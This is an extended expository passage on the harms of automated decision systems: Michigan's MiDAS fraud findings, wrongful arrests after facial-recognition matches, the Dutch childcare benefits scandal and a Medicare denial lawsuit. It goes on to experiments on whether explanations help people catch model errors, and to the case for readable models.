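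A discrepancy like this should have started an inquiry. Gilman describes what happened instead, drawing largely on a federal appeals court's summary of what claimants alleged. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. It searched up to six years back, so many of these people had stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to log in. The agency did not email, write or phone to tell them about the questionnaire. MiDAS recorded fraud if they failed to reply or if they answered yes to one of the questions. Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, writes that the design made people almost certain to admit to fraud by accident.

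Fraud requires intent, but this process included no serious check for it. The claimants say that nobody at the agency considered whether a wrong answer was a lie or an honest mistake. The letters that eventually demanded payment did not give the facts behind the accusation. To contest it, a claimant had to work out which week, possibly years earlier, the state thought she had lied about, and then find proof that she hadn't. Some of the accused had never received any unemployment benefits.

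### The penalty before the review

Once MiDAS had recorded fraud, the claimant lost the right to benefits and faced penalties. Michigan charged a penalty of 400% of the disputed amount, the highest rate in the country. Someone accused of wrongly claiming $2,000 could therefore owe $10,000 before interest, including repayment of the $2,000. Many people faced penalties of between $10,000 and $50,000, and a few faced more than $187,000. The state collected the money by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages.

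Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but according to the court's summary, the agency often sent its letters to the wrong address or did not send them at all. Most people learned of the decision only after the deadline had passed. Those who phoned the agency's helpline had less than a one in ten chance of reaching anyone.

According to Charette, a later review found that MiDAS had made false accusations in 85% of the 40,195 cases it decided by algorithm alone, or about 34,000. Staff had some involvement in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those, about 10,000, were still false accusations. The lower error rate is some evidence that human review helped, though the agency may have sent staff a different kind of case. (The 93% error rate often given for MiDAS comes from a 2016 review of about 22,000 findings.)

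The agency had reason to be pleased with these results, because the money it held from fraud cases and fines grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year. On a balance sheet, money paid by people who had been falsely accused looked the same as money recovered from actual fraud.

Judges who reviewed individual cases saw the problem early. One wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". According to newspaper reporting that Gilman cites, agency managers complained about critical judges to a top official in the hearings system, who then pressured those judges. The judges' decisions helped the people who had managed to appeal, but the state kept using MiDAS to accuse others until 2015, when it stopped the automatic findings under pressure from the federal government, the press and a class action.

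In criminal cases, a wrong output can put someone in jail before it is reviewed. Police arrested Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, in July 2025 for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes the claims in her lawsuit. A woman caught on surveillance cameras at several banks had used a fake identity card. An investigator in West Fargo ran the card's photograph through facial recognition software, which returned Lipps's social media picture as a possible lead. A detective in neighbouring Fargo then requested a warrant, allegedly without investigating properly, although Lipps differed from the woman on camera in build, facial features and tattoos.

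Lipps spent nearly six months in custody, though not all of it because of the software. Tennessee held her for part of that time while she resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. North Dakota then set bail at $100,000, which she could not pay. She and her lawyer produced bank records that would have cleared her in July as well, because they showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Prosecutors then dropped the charges, and she was free on Christmas Eve.

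Fargo denies all her allegations and has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, as Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports. But in March 2026, the police chief at the time acknowledged "investigative errors" and said officers should not have used the facial recognition tool.

### How the losses compound

When Lipps got out of jail, she had lost her home and car. She is suing for $10 million. Jalil Richardson, whom Jacksonville's sheriff had brought from North Carolina after another false match, spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, home and custody of his children, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). Dillon spent only one night in a cell, but he had to borrow money and pledge his truck to get out. He says he then could not work for about a month at the height of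 the crab season and fell behind on his rent.

A fraud finding can also cut off the income a person needs to pay the resulting debt. In Michigan, employers who ran background checks saw the word "fraud" and turned applicants down, so people who were out of work and owed the state thousands of dollars found it harder to get a job. Some lost their homes. It is unclear how many declared bankruptcy, because Gilman gives the number as more than 1,000 in one place and more than 11,000 in another.

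In the Netherlands, the rules for childcare benefits multiplied the losses. The Dutch state pays part of the cost of day care, up to 90% for low-income families. From 2013, the tax authority used a model to flag claims that looked risky. The model associated fraud with low income and ethnic minority status, and its data included whether a parent held a second nationality. Amnesty International found that officials checked the highest-scoring claims by hand, but nobody told them why the model had flagged those claims.

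The model influenced who came under suspicion, but officials decided how much those parents owed. They read the law strictly, so parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs lost the whole year's benefit. Suppose a family's day care costs €12,000 a year, of which the state pays €10,800 and the parents should pay €1,200, but the parents can find receipts for only €1,000. If the tax authority subtracted only the missing €200 from the costs, it would pay 90% of €11,800 and ask for €180 back. Under the strict reading, it would ask for all €10,800, 60 times as much, and it could do this for every year with a missing receipt. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

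Other human choices made matters worse. A fraud team stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents because it suspected the childminding agency they used, a decision that required no risk score. A parliamentary investigation criticised officials for assuming that 80% of the people receiving the benefit were fraudsters. Parents could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong or which document was missing, and their challenges took a very long time to resolve.

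Even with a perfectly fair model, or a lottery, the strict repayment rule would still have ruined families over a missing receipt, although the harm would have been spread more evenly. If the rule had been proportionate but the model unchanged, the tax authority would still have discriminated against immigrants and the poor, but many of the debts would have been in the hundreds of euros. Publishing the model's inputs could therefore have exposed the discrimination, but not the reason the debts were so large. That reason was the repayment rule, which was set by law and court decisions that anyone could have read.

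Gilman reports that up to 30,000 parents were accused and that the authorities took more than 1,600 children from affected families into foster care. We can't tell from the second figure how many of those children would have stayed at home without the debts. The number of victims has grown since the first estimates. Almost 69,000 parents had applied for recognition as victims by the deadline at the start of 2024, and the Dutch government has accepted more than half of them.

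### Few appeals and slow corrections

Appeals are supposed to catch wrong decisions, but they only help people who file them. This limit is central to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States. Many older Americans get Medicare coverage through a private insurer, which decides how long to pay for a nursing home or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, developed nH Predict, a program that uses earlier patients' records to estimate how long a patient will need such care.

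The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used predictions from nH Predict to cut off payment against doctors' advice, and kept doing so although more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. They also allege that the company counted on most people not to appeal, and that only about 0.2% do. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and says it is a guide to help staff and families plan a patient's care.

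If the families' figures are right, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the 9,980 denials that nobody appealed would stand. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so fewer than 90% of those 9,980 may have been wrong. But even if only one in ten were wrong, 998 wrongful denials would go uncorrected, about 55 for each one reversed on appeal. A high reversal rate is therefore a reason to check the denials that nobody appealed, which an insurer could do by reviewing a random sample.

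The 0.2% may be lower than the appeal rate in the wider system. KFF, a health policy research group, found that patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the requests for advance approval that private Medicare insurers denied in 2023, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 82% of the denials they reconsidered. Those figures cover every kind of treatment and every insurer, so they are not direct evidence about the claims against nH Predict. Still, nearly nine in ten denials went unchallenged. The pressure to give up is especially strong with nursing care, because a family that appeals may have to pay for each further day or take the patient home while it waits.

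In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the families' seven claims. The judge let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty to deal in good faith go ahead, because the insurance documents had said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The judge also excused the families from first completing Medicare's appeals process. The case then moved into discovery, when the families can demand internal documents about how UnitedHealth used the predictions.

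For people who do win, reversing the decision and making up for the loss are separate steps, often years apart.

| Case | Action against the person | Reversal | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Dillon | Arrest, August 2024 | Charges dropped, October 2024 | Lawsuit filed 2026 |
| Angela Lipps | Arrest, July 2025 | Charges dropped, December 2025 | Lawsuit filed September 2026; Fargo seeks dismissal |
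| MiDAS | Automatic fraud findings, from October 2013 | Automatic findings stopped, 2015 | $20.8 million in refunds, 2017; $20 million settlement, 2024 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Automated risk selection, from 2013 | Government resigned, January 2021 | Up to €30,000 each promised; payments late |

The state was partly responsible for the delay in Michigan. It apologised in January 2017 and dropped criminal charges against 186 people, but kept fighting the main class action. That July an appeals court threw the case out because the claimants had missed the deadline to sue. The state's supreme court later revived it, and the $20 million settlement followed in 2024. Two of the companies that worked on MiDAS settled a separate suit for a total of $180,000. A third suit concerned people whom the agency had forced to repay money before deciding their appeals. It led to a $55 million settlement,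 which was still awaiting final approval in April 2025.

In the Netherlands, compensation for victims was still delayed when Gilman wrote in spring 2026, more than five years after the government fell. Compensation also does little about the records an accusation creates. It took nearly a year to clear Dillon's arrest from his record, and according to the ACLU, a county website removed his mugshot only after a television reporter intervened. His lawyers believe his photographs are still in the database, where every new search will compare them with another suspect's face.

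## Do people who are shown a model's workings catch its mistakes?

Several people in the cases so far could have stopped a wrong output before it did damage. Leasing staff read Mary Louis's score, doctors saw risk scores for their own patients, and police officers read the similarity score that led them to Robert Dillon. They knew little or nothing about how the model had reached its answer, and a common proposal is to give such people that information. Researchers have tested this in experiments that show some people a model's workings and others only its answers. People who see the workings are often more likely to follow good advice, but in most of these experiments they are no better at rejecting bad advice.

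### Accuracy, trust and caught errors

An explanation can make an operator's decisions more accurate, increase the operator's trust in the model, or help the operator reject the model's wrong outputs. Only rejecting wrong outputs protects the people the model is wrong about, and operators can get worse at this even as their accuracy and trust rise.

Suppose a model advises caseworkers on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right in 80 of them. Caseworkers who see only the advice follow 64 of the 80 right answers and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they get 74 decisions right. With explanations, they follow 76 of the right answers but reject only 8 of the wrong ones, so they get 84 right. This is an improvement overall, because caseworkers' mistaken overrides harm 4 people instead of 16. But the model's own errors harm 12 people instead of 10, and a report that gave only the average accuracy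 would leave out that increase.

An experiment can't show how explanations affect people's response to wrong advice unless some of the advice in it is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations made participants more accurate, but all the advice in the study was correct. The same explanations might also make wrong advice more convincing.

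People's trust in a model is a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are or whether they catch its errors. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested software that recommends insulin doses and explains them in line with medical knowledge. Junior clinicians became more accurate and senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed, but both groups became more confident. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning that contained errors. Their trust in the reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with its conclusion, and they spotted fewer errors when they trusted it more.

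Showing people how a model works does not reliably make them use the model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to forecast bicycle rentals and showed some of them graphs of how a readable model worked. Those who saw the graphs were only slightly more willing to rely on the model, and the difference could be due to chance. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts clearly made them more willing to rely on it.

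### Pricing flats with the formula in view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a weighted sum, which is about the most readable kind of model. In four experiments, 3,800 people used its predictions to help them estimate the selling prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York. The simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

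The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practised on ten flats, learning the true price after each, and then went through twelve new ones. For each new flat they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last flat was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model's formula valued bathrooms without regard to the number of bedrooms, so it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. The predicted price was therefore much too high, and anyone who could see the formula could in principle see why.

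Participants who saw the two-factor formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. Yet on the three-bathroom flat, those who saw a formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than those who saw only the number. On ordinary flats, participants followed the simple visible model no more closely than a hidden one with eight factors, though on average they would have done better to copy the model. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results, so unfamiliarity with New York prices does not explain them.

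The test also included a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who had a model did worse on this flat than a comparison group without one, and those who could see the model's formula did worst.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the price of all twelve flats before they learned about the model. They then saw its predictions beside their own estimates, which they could revise. This time, participants who saw the formula corrected the model's predictions for the odd flats about as well as those who did not, and better than participants who saw the formula in the first two experiments. The researchers suspect that making an estimate first had led people to look properly at the flat. The comparison with the earlier experiments is weaker evidence than random assignment within one experiment would be, because the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the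 amount of practice.

The fourth experiment did assign its remedy, a red warning, at random. Half of the 800 participants saw it on two odd flats. It told them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take this into account. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the formula again corrected the price less than those who didn't. The warning led people to correct more and essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

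Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two causes of the gap. One is overload, where a screen full of numbers about the model draws attention away from the flat. The other is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person already has in view. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's output. Those who knew the formula could work out the inflated price, so the number they saw was high. The others wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low, and seeing that lower number improved their final estimates. But the gap remained in the fourth experiment, which had no guessing step, so this kind of anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

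The participants were members of the public recruited online, and their judgments did not affect any real tenants or patients. One might expect trained professionals to notice more mistakes.

### Heat maps over an X-ray

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial, led by Sarah Jabbour, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician judged two cases without help, then three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians saw only the model's ratings, while the rest also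 saw heat maps marking the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with each model.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When the model treated old age as a sign of pneumonia, the heat maps revealed the fault by highlighting signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in patients who did not have it. With the biased model, the heat maps improved accuracy by about two points, but the plausible range ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial does not settle whether they help a little. On average, clinicians who had the biased model and its heat maps were less accurate than clinicians with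 no model.

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not why. A bright patch over the lung could mean that the model has detected an infection, or that it has picked up something irrelevant in the same place. A bright patch over the spine warns people only if they ask why the model would rely on that area. As Jabbour put it, "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

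Some explanations also misrepresent the model, because methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured the effect of this using a simulated classifier whose true rule they knew. They showed 200 people graphs with highlighted stretches that overlapped 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part the classifier used. People predicted the classifier's decisions less well at 70% and 55% than at 100%. But even with fully correct highlights, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier was using.

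*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations. It excluded another 90 papers because no health professional had evaluated the explanations, and it calls research in this growing field methodologically fragile. In the 51 studies, heat maps and similar methods improved clinicians' opinions of a system more clearly than they improved clinicians' decisions. The results looked better for explanations that showed comparable cases or named features that doctors use.

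Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, gave 76 dermatologists 16 images each, half showing melanoma, a skin cancer, and half showing harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw each image with only the software's diagnosis. Later they saw the same images with an explanation that described a recognised feature of melanomas or moles and marked where it was. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which means each dermatologist correctly diagnosed, on average, slightly less than half an image more. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

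The explanations always came in the second round, so part of the gain could have come from a second look or closer attention. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, which makes it less likely that the dermatologists relied on their first answers. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. It showed every explanation the software produced, including low-confidence ones, while the new study showed only the most confident. The researchers think the extra material may have confused people, which would fit the overload found in the study with the flats.

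### Reasons in words

Language models can explain an answer in ordinary prose, which is much easier to follow than a heat map, though the explanation may not truthfully describe how the model reached its answer. The most encouraging trial is reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In it, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and a scan. One group worked without help. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

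Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but the figures on what doctors did with wrong advice don't support that very well.

| Advice | Model's first diagnosis right | Doctors followed it when right | Doctors followed it when wrong |
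|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 15 of 20 cases | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 13 of 20 cases | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 cases | 91–94% | 30% |

Doctors who read the model's step-by-step reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as doctors who saw no reasoning. They did better mainly because they accepted more of the right diagnoses, and because the model was right in one more case when it wrote out its steps. The step-by-step format still came out ahead when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. They found no significant benefit when they kept only the cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. The step-by-step group saw only four wrong diagnoses, too few for a firm conclusion about catching errors.

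Doctors accepted a wrong first choice at least twice as often when shown a ranked list of five diagnoses as when shown a single diagnosis. This was the most surprising effect, because alternatives might seem a good way to make a doctor doubt the first choice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop considering others.

A smaller experiment shows even more clearly that accuracy can rise without people catching more errors. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam and answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but few could solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, so one can calculate from the published accuracy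 figures how many wrong answers each group rejected.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |

People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more of the right answers but were no better at spotting the wrong ones. Those who saw a one-sided argument accepted more of both. Palod and colleagues recommend giving arguments for and against, the only format that raised the rejection of wrong answers by more than a point. The increase was six points, which could easily be chance with 25 people in each group, and people shown this format still rejected only about half of the wrong answers, as they would have by tossing a coin.

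People can also find reassurance in details that don't indicate whether a model is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from a model that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some also saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not these two conclusions agreed. Participants still followed the advice more when they saw the conclusions agree, and seeing them disagree did not make participants more careful. Written explanations, tested separately, raised overall accuracy but also made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong.

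The pattern is common but not universal. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that one form of help from a model raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been chance. In one of several tasks in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who read a language model's explanations recovered from its errors least often, though the differences were not significant. In another, people who read explanations agreed most often with right answers and recovered most often from wrong ones.

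### Why an explanation may not raise the alarm

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Checking takes effort, and most outputs of a reasonably good model are right, so a busy operator learns that accepting them is usually safe. An explanation is supposed to make people check more, but it can also make them check less, because someone who has read a reason may feel they have already checked.

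When the dermatologists had explanations, their gaze settled on about 17 points per image if they agreed with the software and about 23 if they disagreed. This is only a correlation, since difficult images may cause both disagreement and closer inspection, but it suggests that dermatologists will look less closely at a wrong diagnosis if it seems right at first glance.

A further difficulty is that an explanation warns people of an error only if it looks different when the output is wrong. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are right, *r* the share of right outputs that come with a convincing explanation, and *w* the share of wrong outputs that do. The chance that an output with a convincing explanation is right is then

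*rp* / [*rp* + *w*(1 − *p*)].

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and 90% of its right outputs come with convincing explanations. If 85% of its wrong outputs do too, a convincing explanation raises the chance that the output is right only from 80% to 81%. If only 30% of its wrong outputs do, the chance rises to 92%, and an unconvincing explanation becomes a strong reason to investigate. A language model that can write a fluent argument for any answer will explain its wrong answers about as convincingly as its right ones. The biased X-ray model's explanations should rarely have been convincing when it was wrong, because its heat maps highlighted bones instead of lungs, but many clinicians evidently did not see this as a sign of error.

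People also fill gaps in an explanation without noticing. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The participants mostly understood what the explanations showed. But when asked about something an explanation did not cover, they often made up a plausible answer and took it for something they had read. For example, some took a curve showing how the score would change with one input as evidence of that input's importance. Showing participants more explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes.

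### People and models as a team

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), the main meta-analysis on whether people and models do better together than apart, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with a model did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations did not change that.

Two years later, the same researchers repeated their analysis with newer experiments on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Both results were similar to those in the earlier analysis. This time, gains over people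 alone were larger in experiments that included explanations. The researchers call that finding exploratory because those experiments may differ from the others in other ways too.

When a model is more accurate than the people using it, they lose accuracy by overriding it when it is right. The radiologists are an example, since GPT-4 alone did better than every group of doctors, including those who had its help. An organisation that cares only about average accuracy might reasonably tell its staff to defer to such a model, but the patients in the four or five cases it got wrong would then have no protection. Average accuracy is therefore not enough to decide whether human review is worthwhile. If reviewers do catch a few grave errors, they may be worth more than the average suggests.

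### What the more successful experiments had in common

Explanations may help more when people also find out whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 of the 74 had told participants the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the person and model together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the range of uncertainty included zero. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. One possible reason is that people must learn to read explanations by seeing which kinds accompany right answers and which accompany wrong ones. However, the comparison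 is between different studies, and only 24 results came from experiments with both explanations and feedback.

In an experiment reported in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) found that people learned to correct a readable model. The researchers deliberately weakened a model of hourly bicycle rentals by training it on too little data, so its graphs contained some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. The 42 participants knew from the start that the model was imperfect. They practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and saw the true number of rentals after each one.

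In a later round without feedback, participants' forecasts were off by 99 bicycles on average, compared with 121 for the model. They also correctly identified the ranges where the model was most wrong in 33% of attempts, compared with 17% expected from guessing. Half the participants could question a chatbot and half had a written guide, which made no difference. Everyone saw the graphs, so the experiment can't show whether people beat the model because they could see its workings, because they had practised with feedback, or because they already knew that few people cycle in a gale.

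An explanation may be more useful when people can check it against what they already know. The bicycle graphs and the melanoma explanations both allowed this. A dermatologist, for example, can look at the marked spot and decide whether the feature is there. But the exam candidates had to judge an argument about physics they could not check. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance on a model depends more on whether they can verify a claim themselves than on whether they get an explanation. This can't be the only factor, because the clinicians in the Michigan trial knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, and the explanations still didn't help them.

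Even explanations that help people tend to help much less than they could. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive writing with a model's help. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. But in that experiment and another on judging the tone of reviews, people could have gained roughly 10% to 15% in accuracy if they had fully used the information in the texts that the explanations could have helped them find.

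*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand the system and those that make them consider the evidence for themselves. The better results with the flats came from the second approach. The red warning directed people's attention to the flat, and making an estimate in advance led them to form their own view before they saw the model's. Neither explained more about how the model worked. Mishra and colleagues mention a related method called cognitive forcing, which makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. It reduces over-reliance but requires more effort from people.

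Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot to help people read explanations of a model. It detects when a question goes beyond what an explanation can answer, tells the user, and offers another explanation that does answer it. In a test with 316 people, those who used the chatbot were better at recognising conclusions that the explanation did not support. The researchers did not test whether these people would also catch more of the model's errors.

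Many of the operators in earlier sections would struggle to reproduce these conditions. Landlords get no feedback on the applicants they reject, and a tax official with hundreds of flagged claims has little time to form an independent view of each. An automatic warning about unusual cases would be easier, but it requires knowing which cases the model handles badly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect those cases, but that model could also be faulty.

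The researchers found the flaw by reading the model's formula, which placed an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, and they designed a flat to exploit it. Participants had the same formula on the screen and mostly missed the problem, but they were pricing one flat after another, while the researchers were examining the model itself. A readable model, such as the one Amsterdam built for welfare applications, can be examined in the same way before anyone uses it on a real case.

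## What inspecting a whole model reveals

People working outside the development team or alongside it have inspected three whole models, one for pneumonia and two for welfare fraud. Their experience suggests that an inspection can catch a fault in a model's formula that operators would miss. A fault that depends on which people the model is used on tends to appear only when somebody compares the model's outputs with what those people had done.

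### A rule about asthma

In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which costs less and avoids the dangers of a hospital stay. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

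The project was also testing a method that produces if-then rules. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that one night it produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers raised this with the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

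The model predicted deaths among people who had received the usual care, while the hospital wanted to know who needed that care. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die when they go straight to intensive care, and 25% would die at home. The records would show only the 5% death rate. A model trained on them would rate these patients as safe to send home and still pass an accuracy test, because the patients in the test data had also received intensive care. As with the cost label in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, the model accurately predicted the wrong thing. Caruana points out that the same model could suit an insurer, who needs to know how many patients will survive with their usual treatment.

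The researchers could have repaired the neural network, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they abandoned it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive treatment, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective without anyone knowing. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It was less accurate and had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

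Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and built a more flexible model that people could still read. It has the form

log-odds of death = *β* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + *g*₁(age, cancer) + …

Here *β* is a constant, each *f* is a graph of how one input changes the risk, and each *g* is a heat map for a pair of inputs. The model adds up the values for a patient, and every extra point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. A very high fever adds about a point, so it would raise an average patient's risk from 11% to about 25%. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a large collection of decision trees (0.846).

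The asthma pattern turned up again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, two patterns that the original project had missed. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care. An expert can correct such a pattern by redrawing one graph without changing the others. Caruana warns that deleting the asthma column from the data would not solve the problem, presumably because the model would find the same pattern in related inputs such as wheezing.

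The doctors could recognise the fault because the rule contradicted something they knew well, and they knew enough about how hospitals treat asthma to explain it. A fault that agrees with a reader's expectations is harder to notice. For example, the model's graph for age jumps at about 86. Caruana and colleagues wondered whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently or whether the jump was an accident of the data. A doctor who expects older patients to be at greater risk might see nothing odd in the jump.

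Nobody used the neural network to send patients home, so we can't know how many people the discovery protected. Reading a whole model also gets harder as models grow. The same paper describes a model of the same type that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. It has more than 4,000 terms, and the researchers examined only the six that added most to the predicted risk of each of three patients.

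### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should base high-stakes decisions on readable models rather than on black boxes with explanations attached. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand.

An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misleads people in one case in ten, and they can't tell which. Even an explanation that predicts the outputs perfectly may rely on different inputs than the model does. If a model uses age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race, an explanation that refers to race might predict its outputs well, but a judge who read it would misunderstand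 how the model works.

Rudin contends that readable models are often no less accurate than others when the data are a table of meaningful inputs, such as age or number of arrests, though many people assume that readability reduces accuracy. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Using fewer inputs also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

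Rudin thinks the market favours black boxes because a company can hardly charge for a model made of three rules that anyone could copy. One proposal would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder one would make organisations report how accurate readable models were on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, restates the stricter proposal so that whoever deploys a black box must prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. That would probably amount to a ban in most cases, since a developer can hardly prove that every possible attempt to build such a model would fail, even after several have.

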